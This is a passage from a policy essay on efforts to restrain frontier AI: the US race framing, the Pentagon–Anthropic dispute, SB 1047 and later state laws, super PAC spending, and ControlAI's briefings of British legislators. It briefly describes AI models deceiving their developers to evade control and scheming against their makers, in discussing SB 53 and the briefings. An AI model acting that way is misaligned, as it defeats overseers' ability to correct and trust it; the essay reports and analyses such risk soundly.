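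Aschenbrenner knew the warning. He devoted a chapter to the danger of losing control, which he called an unsolved problem but thought researchers could solve. He wanted the United States to have a comfortable lead so that it could slow down at the most dangerous moment. In the terms of Grace's game, he favored racing because he saw an enormous prize and a chance of disaster too low to deter him. His example suggests that some people who hear both halves of the warning still won't want to stop. But he believed a milder version of the warning than Soares or Yudkowsky does, and he had money at stake, having started an investment firm based on the same forecasts.

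Aschenbrenner's plan depends on the leader being willing to give up some of its lead to work on safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that a racing country would do so. In their simple model, an AI is safe as long as its capability stays below the level its makers can currently handle. Safety research raises that level, but someone also has to keep the AI's capability below it, which competitive pressure makes harder. Much safety research measures risks, and this is far less useful to people who intend to carry on whatever they find. Racing also leaves researchers less time to study each generation of AI before the next arrives. This is a good reply to Aschenbrenner, unless the alternative to an American lead is a Chinese lead under the same pressures.

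People close to power read the essay, including Ivanka Trump, who recommended it online that September. In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission defined AGI as AI that would surpass the best human minds at every task, which is closer to what other people call superintelligence. It recommended long-term federal contracts for AI and data-centre companies, and the highest priority rating for their supplies under defence purchasing rules.

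The commission's stated reason was American leadership over China. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. The recommendation did not mention that AI might escape control. Aschenbrenner may have helped make the idea respectable, but the commission exists to study the Chinese challenge and was already concerned with rivalry. Its proposal is a good example of thinking from the bottom of the valley, but poor evidence that a warning about extinction put anyone there. The commission also had no power to carry out the proposal.

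The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by describing the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". The race matters, according to the plan, because the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits. Officials proposed to remove regulations, build data centres faster and sell American AI to allies. AI companies had asked for much of this. In its advice to the government that March, OpenAI had sought relief from state AI laws and presented lighter rules as a way to stay ahead of China.

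The plan also included some ideas from safety researchers. It noted that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular answer, and it recommended research into control and interpretability (working out what happens inside a model). It justified this research by saying that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. The plan also called for officials to test frontier models for national-security risks, but it did not discuss human extinction.

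In November 2025 President Trump signed an order creating the Genesis Mission, which he called "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Despite that comparison, the mission differed from the commission's proposal. The order directed the Department of Energy to combine government scientific data and computing power on one platform, train AI models for science on it, and use AI agents to test hypotheses and automate research. The fields it listed included nuclear energy, biotechnology, critical materials and semiconductors. Trump justified the mission by citing a "race for global technology dominance", as well as faster scientific discovery and economic growth. Superintelligence was not among the goals. The mission might still speed up AI in general, since models that automate physics research may help automate AI research.

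Of the four documents, only Aschenbrenner's essay takes extinction risk seriously, and he had no official post. The commission wrote about China, and the White House about China, business and science. Official reasons can be incomplete, and some of the companies lobbying for the Action Plan would not have existed without earlier warnings about superintelligence. Even so, American officials had reasons to race that did not depend on extinction warnings, including ChatGPT's commercial success and the release of strong Chinese models such as DeepSeek's in January 2025.

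The administration also took steps in 2025 that would make no sense if it saw AI as a decisive weapon. The Action Plan encouraged American companies to release open-weight models, which anyone can download, including people in China. That December, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful AI chip but not its newest, to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. The White House appears to have been racing for markets and prestige, which puts it on the near side of the valley, though some of its supporters were urging it down the slope.

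### The Pentagon and Anthropic

By early 2026 one part of the government did want more control over AI, and how it sought that control is relevant to whether anyone should trust it with a superintelligence. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic had received a security clearance after 18 months of vetting, and it had a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms forbade the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine attacks people without human direction.

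According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon told Anthropic in the autumn of 2025 to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei told officials that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He also argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not anticipated when they wrote existing laws. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract, under a heading about replacing "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism".

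Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to compel it to provide Claude without limits.

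Amodei refused publicly the day before the deadline. On the 27th Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. The same day, Hegseth announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, including work unrelated to the military. Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws.

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair process. She wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, but that officials had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticising them. She pointed out that they had threatened to declare the company essential to national security days before calling it a danger. While the case continued, they were also discussing the use of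 its new model, Mythos, for sensitive work.

The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the other law on 25 September, by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a company that builds limits into its models might also stop them from doing work the Pentagon considered necessary and authorised. The two judges accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions and said they did not dispute Lin's conclusions. The dissenting judge did not think the law covered a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions.

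The win in California was not enough to protect Anthropic's customers, because the government only had to win once to create legal risks for contractors that rely on Claude (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the administration opposed the request in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to agree because it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

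The Pentagon had a reasonable principle on its side. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, Thayer (2026) objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* to a vital supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of its technology. Citizens can't vote out Amodei as they can a president, and few people would want every arms manufacturer to decide which lawful operations its weapons may be used in. If Hegseth had simply cancelled the contract, this would have been an ordinary disagreement about who decides how the military uses a supplier's technology.

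His actual conduct is a better reason for distrust. Anthropic told the military that Claude was not reliable enough for a particular lethal use, and the military's leaders treated this as insubordination, even though Hegseth had called the company's worries understandable. A government that punishes a supplier for such a warning would be a bad owner of anything more dangerous, because someone on the project would eventually have to tell it to stop. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act was also the closest the US government had come to taking over a frontier model. He made it because Claude was useful, in a dispute over contract terms that did not involve extinction.

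The dispute should also make people cautious about the insider approach. Few organisations concerned about extinction risk had better access to the Pentagon than Anthropic, yet its clearance and private emails did not protect two modest limits. Its opponents also used its public statements against it. The government defended its measures partly by complaining of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Amodei's essays were in the official record of the case. Foretek (2026) reported in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* that a think tank supporting the Pentagon pointed the appeals court to Anthropic's own statements about the threat frontier models pose to the world. But silence would not have settled the argument over the contract, and Lin's ruling rested on Anthropic's right to speak.

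### Who would enforce a halt

Distrust of security agencies creates a practical problem for people who want to stop superintelligence. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, published by MIRI, share much of this distrust. They consider a future in which the United States races to build advanced AI and uses it to dominate AI development everywhere, as Aschenbrenner proposed. They call this project unacceptably dangerous and rate its risks of losing control, war and lasting authoritarian rule as high. Even so, they address much of their report to the national-security agencies and do not conclude that campaigners should avoid those agencies.

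Barnett and Scher's preferred plan is an "off switch", meaning the technical equipment, laws and institutions that would let countries halt dangerous AI development together. They would build it before everyone agrees that a halt is necessary, because building it in an emergency would take too long. Governments would have to find and monitor large collections of AI chips, evaluate how people were using them, prevent the theft of models and, if necessary, enforce the restrictions. An open letter can persuade a willing company to stop, but stopping an unwilling company or a foreign government with a hidden data centre requires inspectors and intelligence officers. They add that the same abilities would help against terrorism and other threats, so an agency could want an off switch without believing that AI will kill everyone.

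This is a strong reply to anyone who wants a worldwide halt without involving states. It is weaker against people who would rather rely on safety research at the companies, though they then need the companies to restrain themselves. It also leaves a serious danger in place, because an agency that can locate and shut down every large AI data centre could instead shut down everyone else's and keep its own. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of a bad lock-in, in which harmful values or rulers become permanent, as medium even under their own plan.

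Which of these an agency did would depend heavily on why its leaders thought they had the power. If campaigners promote the off switch as a tool against terrorists and China, without mentioning extinction, they may get the monitoring without the restraint. Outside supervision would matter too. Anthropic could challenge the Pentagon because it knew what officials had done and could take them to court. In a classified programme, an engineer who thought the system was unsafe might have no judge or newspaper to turn to, much like the Chicago scientists in 1945.

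## California's SB 1047 and the state laws that followed

In 2024, as people in Washington began to talk about a race for AI, California legislators tried to write rules to prevent an AI catastrophe. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 that February. Three outside groups formally sponsored the bill and helped draft it, as California allows: Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement the year before. Both houses passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

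### What the bill required

The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 operations (a hundred trillion trillion) and more than $100 million of computing to train, along with some expensive modifications of those models. Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut down every copy the developer controlled, write a safety protocol, and publish a redacted version of that protocol.

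Before releasing the model, the developer had to test whether it could cause a "critical harm", and hold it back if the risk was unreasonable. Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from an AI acting with little human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime for a person.

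Outside auditors would have checked each developer every year from 2026. Developers would have had 72 hours to report safety incidents, including a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers and made the operators of large computing clusters check who their customers were. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training computation, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model whose training computation cost $1 billion, the maximum would have been $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for later ones.

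Soares's summary, that the bill more or less required annual safety reports, therefore understates its requirements. But he is right that legislators weakened it. An April draft, California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), exempted developers only if they could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a model had a hazardous capability or came close to one. The final version required them to take reasonable care. In August Wiener also dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models and the threat of perjury charges for false statements to the state.

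### The votes and the veto

The Senate first approved the bill in May by 32 votes to 1, according to California Compute's *sb 1047 veto*. By August the opposition had organised. The Assembly passed the amended bill by 49 to 15, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024), or by 48 to 16 in other counts. The Senate agreed to the amended bill by 30 to 9. Overriding a governor's veto takes two-thirds of each house, and the Assembly majority was five or six votes short of that.

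Hinton, Bengio and Elon Musk supported the bill. Anthropic, after winning some of the changes it wanted, wrote that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. OpenAI, like many others in Silicon Valley, opposed the bill (Gluck, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, 2024), arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. Other critics feared that developers would stop releasing open models if they were held responsible for what others did with them. Former House speaker Nancy Pelosi thought the bill would hurt innovation.

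Polls from the two sides of the SB 1047 debate gave opposite results. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found in late August that 70% of Californians supported the bill. The state's Chamber of Commerce found 28% in support and 46% against, after telling people that the bill could mean heavy fines for small start-ups and drive companies out of California. Most respondents had probably never heard of the bill before the poll, so the gap mostly reflects how each pollster described it, and a governor could safely ignore either result.

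On 29 September, Newsom explained his decision in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024). He objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored how people used a model, so a large system doing something trivial would face the same strict standards as one making critical decisions. He wanted rules based on evidence about where the technology was heading. But he said there was a problem to solve, and he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

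### Would naming extinction have helped?

Soares had advised the drafters to name extinction and to ask for rules strong enough to prevent it. The bill's findings instead mention weapons of mass destruction, which AI might help to create if it was "not properly subject to human controls". The clauses on autonomous behaviour suggest that the drafters were also thinking of loss of control, but a legislator could read the findings without learning that some of the bill's backers feared human extinction.

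In the comments on MIRI's *A case for courage*, a critic sided with the drafter who had thought the bill slightly too controversial. The critic argued that a stronger bill would have been easier to attack and that fewer people would have seen it as a step in the right direction. The critic also questioned whether a stronger bill would have won over any opponents, and said it would not have won over the AI companies and investors whose lobbying had probably persuaded Newsom to veto the bill.

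Soares replied that he had wanted a bill that began with the danger, as scientists and industry leaders described it, and was designed to deal with it, rather than the same bill with more restrictions. As he remembers it, he told the drafters that his version was less likely to become law but would do more for the public debate, and would matter much more if it did pass. He warned that this memory could be hindsight. He and the drafters therefore disagree more about whether a bill is worth introducing mainly to change public debate than about how legislators would have voted.

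He also thinks SB 1047 did harm because it required so little, which implied that yearly reports could handle the problem and that serious people did not mention extinction. He suspects that it helped turn Vance and Senator Ted Cruz against regulation and hardened Newsom and Pelosi against it. The evidence is mixed. The remarks he quotes from Cruz and Vance are about regulation in general, and both men had ample reason to make them without SB 1047. Pelosi's response fits his account better. According to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), she thanked Newsom after the veto for helping "small entrepreneurs and academia — not big tech — to dominate", which suggests that she did see the bill as favoring large companies. Newsom's response fits poorly, because he understood and said that the bill was about catastrophe but still vetoed it.

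The bill's softer wording did not hide what its sponsors believed, since anyone who looked up the Center for AI Safety could easily find its statement about extinction. The bill may have had the disadvantages of both approaches, because opponents could still call its backers alarmists, while undecided readers could not learn from the text why its backers were alarmed.

Newsom's decision to sign SB 53, another Wiener bill, on 29 September 2025 is more informative than his veto of SB 1047 exactly a year earlier. SB 53 also covers only models above 10^26 operations, and it puts its heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. His main objection to SB 1047 applied just as well to SB 53, so it probably didn't decide the veto. SB 53 required much less of companies, and an expert panel he had appointed had recommended its general approach. This is fairly good evidence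 for the drafters' view that a weaker bill stood a better chance. It does not show that a small concession would have saved SB 1047, because SB 53 was far weaker and came a year later. It also doesn't show whether a blunter bill would have lost in 2024 but changed the debate by 2026, since nobody introduced one.

A former organiser at PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development of more powerful AI, wrote in the same discussion about spending a year trying to recruit people through other grievances. The organiser had expected them to start worrying about extinction later, as some people become vegan for the environment and then start to care about animals. But when a Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI shared PauseAI's material, nobody joined, and campaigns about copyright attracted little attention. The organiser now thinks PauseAI should put extinction first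 in everything it does. This is one person's experience, and a better-run campaign might have recruited more artists, but it is some evidence against the common assumption that milder complaints are an easy way to recruit people.

Another commenter saw a different problem with Soares's advice. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% may think that many ways of stopping AI would make things worse, and so can't honestly tell an official just to stop it. The commenter compared this to Iranian leftists who said the Shah's regime had to end, and were right in a sense, but got a revolution that turned out very differently from what they wanted. A third person replied that people with this view often don't mention that they would like everyone to stop if it could happen safely. That seems right. Candour requires advisers to say how worried they are, even if they have no simple remedy.

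### What the later laws require

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he announced the expert panel, whose members included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed the bill. In June 2025 the panel recommended more transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. Wiener based SB 53 on those recommendations. New York followed in December with the RAISE Act, sponsored by Assembly member Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, and on 9 September Newsom signed two California bills on auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405.

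| Law | What it requires | Compared with SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California (signed September 2025) | Large developers publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers | No compulsory audits or shutdown capability, and no ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk; fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, New York (signed December 2025, in force January 2027) | Large developers publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours | Same reporting deadline, but no compulsory audits and no ban on risky releases; fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
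| SB 315, Illinois (July 2026) | Independent audits every year from 2028 | Brings back the annual audit, two years later than SB 1047 would have started it |
| SB 813 and AB 1405, California (September 2026) | A framework for independent auditing of AI systems | SB 1047 made audits compulsory and left a state agency to write the rules for them |

SB 53 addresses loss of control more explicitly than SB 1047 did. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading the control of its developer or user, and it requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls in a way that raises that risk. Like SB 1047, though, it sets the threshold for catastrophe far below extinction. SB 53's threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

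SB 1047 failed, but it helped the later bills. It gave them an author, a size threshold that legislators in other states and in Congress have copied, and two years of argument about what to require. Advocates could also tell a cautious governor that they had dropped the parts he disliked. Those parts included the most important provision, which would have forbidden a company to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a company has to describe how it handles such risks but can decide for itself whether to release the model.

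California's retreat also affected New York. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on condition that legislators amend it to bring it closer to SB 53. By then, companies could ask other states not to go further than California's law. The veto of SB 1047 probably did more to set that limit than the bill's timid wording. Since July 2026, states have begun to go further again with independent audits.

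The laws have had a modest effect on the companies so far. The leading developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so the main change is that they can no longer quietly stop. Audits could do more, because an outsider can check whether a company follows its own framework. But even a good auditor has little to enforce if the framework allows the company to continue regardless of its test results.

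### The industry's money

In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The network wanted light federal rules in place of state ones, and it copied its method from the cryptocurrency industry, which had built a large fund to reward friendly candidates and punish hostile ones. Public First, a rival network that supports tighter regulation, appeared months later. Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money not go to elections, as Sledge reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026).

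Leading the Future's first big target was Bores, a candidate in the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. The group spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Sledge analyzed federal records and put the total at $21.3 million, out of $50.7 million that the two networks spent on all primaries. Bores lost to Micah Lasher in June.

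Bores's side had almost twice as much money in this race, so it is hard to say that spending beat him, although people often describe the race as proof that the industry can end the career of anyone who regulates it. The victory also lost the industry a good deal of support. OpenAI's staff protested, and Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million. In October Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. Bores thought the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

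After that, both networks largely avoided close races. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October. Of the 48 congressional candidates that Leading the Future backed, 41 won in November, but many of them had safe seats. Of the 17 that Public First backed, ten won, including Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law. By the groups' own or reported figures, Public First spent more than $63 million over the whole campaign and Leading the Future at least $54 million.

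Leading the Future did badly where it took risks. It and a closely linked committee spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million, depending on the count, on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. She lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Two Republicans in close House races, Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana, also lost after receiving more than $500,000 each in support (Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*). The network also spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then publicly supported state AI rules that its funders opposed.

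Democrats won both houses of Congress, and some of them treated the result as a mandate. In exit polls, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and 56% called AI and data centres crucial or a major factor in their choice. The issue mattered far more to voters than it had in 2024, which gives some support to the claim that concerned voters can offset lobbyists. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, predicted in a syndicated report carried by NDTV Profit that members of Congress would fear opposing voters more than they feared the industry's money.

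It is much less clear that warnings about extinction produced this. The exit poll asked about AI and data centres together, and many successful candidates campaigned against data centres in particular. Voters also worried about jobs and a series of hacks carried out with AI, and the Democrats' wave had causes unrelated to technology. Warnings about extinction were at least present among these concerns. On election night Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, who had won easily, complained that "tech titans" were building bunkers while warning that their own AI might cause human extinction, a line no senator would have expected to draw applause in 2023.

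The campaign also shows how the feared party split could happen. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes Democrats winning by running against technology billionaires, who had given mostly to Republicans. Public First had tried to support both parties, but several of the Republicans it backed lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Anthropic's and Amodei's involvement also gave opponents a new reason to call regulation a scheme by one AI company against its competitors.

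### Washington against the states

The industry also sought federal pre-emption, which would spare it from fighting state laws one at a time. In 2025 Republicans in Congress attached a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to a budget bill. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because the moratorium's supporters had already given up, and even Cruz, who had championed it, voted for removal. Many senators were concerned about children's online safety or states' rights rather than rogue AI. Still, the vote was an almost complete defeat for an industry with good access to the White House.

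Republican leaders tried again that November, as Quinlan reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). When that failed too, Trump issued an executive order on 11 December 2025 that directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also cut off some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws his administration considered "onerous". In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that would treat some state AI laws as already pre-empted. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, has contested each step, arguing that neither the president nor an agency can cancel a state's laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

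The pressure can work without a change in the law. In Colorado, legislators replaced their 2024 AI law with a milder one before any court had ruled on suits by the Justice Department and Musk's company xAI. In Utah, the White House wrote to the Senate's Republican leader in February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, that would have required the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts that the bill had cleared a House committee without a dissenting vote and then died in the Senate. Four months later Fiefia beat a sitting Republican senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. Many things can decide a state primary, but defying the White House over AI plainly did not stop Republican voters from choosing him.

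Industry groups argue that fifty sets of rules would be expensive to follow, especially for small firms. The Computer & Communications Industry Association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimated that pre-emption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of that would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out. The complaint is reasonable for laws about chatbots or hiring software, which can affect thousands of businesses, but it is weak against SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because they require almost nothing of a start-up that can't afford to train a frontier model.

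Some legislators in both parties were willing to pre-empt state laws in exchange for federal rules. In June 2026 Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, circulated a House draft that would override state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Within two weeks, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states had signed a letter opposing such a freeze. The pair's narrower FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. These are the main subjects of the state laws on catastrophic risk.

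After the election, Trahan changed her position and proposed on 19 November that the federal law should be a floor, overriding weaker state laws but leaving more protective ones in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of the month. Trahan may go ahead without him. From January the Democrats will have at least 56 seats in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes, and Trump can veto whatever passes. The same obstacles protect state laws, because a bill to override them would also have to pass Congress.

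At a conference in Washington on 1 December, Fiefia, Butler and Matt Schruers, who heads the computer industry association, debated what Congress should do. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Fiefia and Butler did not expect a comprehensive federal law within a year, and that Schruers doubted how comprehensive any law would be. Fiefia was willing to leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, but not to wait three years for it to deal with them. He plans to reintroduce his bill in the Utah legislature in the coming session.

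## ControlAI's briefings of British parliamentarians

SB 1047's drafters kept extinction out of their bill. In December 2024, about two months after Newsom vetoed it, a small British campaign group called ControlAI began warning politicians about extinction directly. Its staff wrote to politicians they had never met and asked for 45-minute meetings, where they said that AI might kill everyone. They then asked each politician to sign a public statement, and kept count. This is the best-documented attempt to warn legislators plainly, though most of the record comes from ControlAI and people close to it.

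ControlAI calls its method the Direct Institutional Plan. The group drafts laws against superintelligence, explains the danger to everyone involved in democratic decisions (legislators, officials, journalists and civil society groups), and asks each of them to take a public position. In the British briefings, the advisers speak plainly about extinction, but in private.

### Uninformed or unpersuaded

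Gabriel Alfour, who devised the plan, explained the theory behind it in February 2026. He divides political work into four steps: getting a politician's attention, informing them, persuading them to care, and giving them something to do. He thinks persuasion is the easiest step, because almost everyone already wants to stay alive. In his view, most AI policy groups act as if it were the hard part, so they worry about respectability and the Overton window. He thinks politicians mostly lack time to hear about superintelligence and knowledge of the basic facts. Once they have both, they still need something useful to do, since a single legislator has little power.

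Alfour attributes the rarity of this approach to what he calls "The Spectre", a set of habits and incentives in the AI safety community. He argues that people there fear looking extreme, enjoy clever plans and have friends at AI companies, so they have spent a decade on respectable alternatives to telling people about the risk of extinction. In his view, each alternative can be defended on its merits, but together they have delayed the warning to politicians and the public by ten years.

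ControlAI had tried some of the alternatives itself. It ran short campaigns on the Bletchley summit, the European Union's AI Act and deepfakes, partly to get its funding started. After raising money for a longer campaign on superintelligence, it began with traditional methods, but Alfour found it hard to tell what these had achieved. One critic called the deepfakes campaign misleading and suspected its real purpose was to slow down AI. Alfour denied that it had misled anyone. The critic's suspicion is a small example of the distrust Soares expects when campaigners talk about something other than their main worry.

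Alfour's theory that politicians are merely uninformed about extinction risk can be tested. If he is right, many of them should take a public position after one honest conversation. If the subject is too strange for them, they are likely to listen politely and do nothing. He says experts had predicted that they would do nothing and advised ControlAI to work on current issues instead.

A reader of his essay thought this test was too easy. The reader argued that information might be enough to get a gesture from politicians, such as signing a vague statement, but that they must believe the underlying argument to make a real decision, such as passing a law that stops companies from making a great deal of money. Alfour replied that it is easy to call whatever has not happened yet the real thing. He wants a series of public acts, each harder and more important than the last. That plan is sensible,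 but it means the early signatures matter mainly if harder acts follow.

### Inside a briefing

ControlAI's work with politicians proceeds from cold outreach to a briefing, a signature, a public statement and finally action in Parliament. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (leticiagarcia, 2025), written by an adviser at ControlAI, describes the first six months of this work. A little over a third of the politicians briefed were MPs, who sit in the elected House of Commons, and about as many were peers, who sit in the unelected House of Lords. The rest came from the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

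Around 80–85% of the parliamentarians briefed were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using ChatGPT for simple tasks such as getting help with a speech. MPs typically have three to five staff, many of whom spend their time on constituents' problems, and some peers have no staff at all. The adviser first looked for politicians who were already interested in AI, but writing to everyone worked better than expected. When people did not reply, it was usually because their inboxes were full. Repeated reminders made nobody angry, and a few people were grateful for them. This supports Alfour's claim that politicians lack information, at least among those who agreed to a meeting.

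Campaigners who warn that AI could cause extinction have little authority and must prove the claim themselves. The adviser therefore starts with the one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety published in 2023 and hands over the list of signatories. Two years after publication, it was helping campaigners get a hearing from politicians who did not know them. Some politicians suspect that the chief executives on the list are advertising their products. The adviser answers that Hinton left Google to speak about the risks, and that employees have been willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to do the same.

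The adviser then explains the danger, which listeners often misunderstand in similar ways. Many assume that if an AI misbehaves, an engineer must have programmed it to. The adviser tells them that AI is "grown, not built", meaning that developers train a neural network on large amounts of data and cannot tell how it works by inspecting the result. Some people think a machine must be conscious or evil to scheme against its makers, when it only has to work out that deceiving them would serve its goals. A member of staff thought ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones!" One politician was confident that a company's board would stop any project that was too dangerous.

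A politician's party mattered less than their personal background, such as experience of regulation or a technical education. Labour had also promised to strengthen the AI institute that the Conservatives founded, so supporting it did not signal party allegiance. British politicians are usually too polite to tell visitors that a meeting was a waste of time, so the adviser trusted compliments less than actions, such as signing the statement, introducing a colleague or sponsoring an event. By May 2025, about one in three of the politicians had signed the statement.

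The statement is milder than the briefing. Its first sentence reports that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, so signatories pass on that warning without quite making it themselves. The statement then says that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security". It also asks Britain to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems, which for Labour MPs is a promise made by their own government.

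ControlAI wanted much more than the mild statement that politicians signed. In 2025 the adviser said it wanted a regulator that would license the training of any model above 10^25 operations (a tenth of SB 1047's threshold), track computing hardware, and prohibit superintelligence. The statement isn't deceptive, because the advisers explain the danger and their proposals in person, but a signature is not evidence that a politician supports all of these proposals.

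### Knowing that others know

ControlAI wants to create common knowledge of the danger. An assurance game helps explain why this could matter. In such a game, everyone does best by cooperating, but only if the others cooperate too. Suppose two countries each decide whether to hold back from superintelligence or race to build it, with these illustrative results.

| | They restrain | They race |
|---|---|---|
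| You restrain | 4 for each side | 0 for you, 3 for them |
| You race | 3 for you, 0 for them | 1 for each side |

Both countries do best if both restrain, but a country that restrains alone gets its worst result. Let *p* be the chance that the other country restrains. On average, restraining is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, so restraining is the better choice if *p* is above one half.

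Suppose both governments have heard the warning in private and believe it. If each thinks there is only a 40% chance that the other will show restraint, both will race and get a payoff of 1, although both would prefer 4. Another private briefing on the danger wouldn't help, because each needs evidence about the other and about what the other expects of it. Public statements, debates and lists of names can provide some of that evidence.

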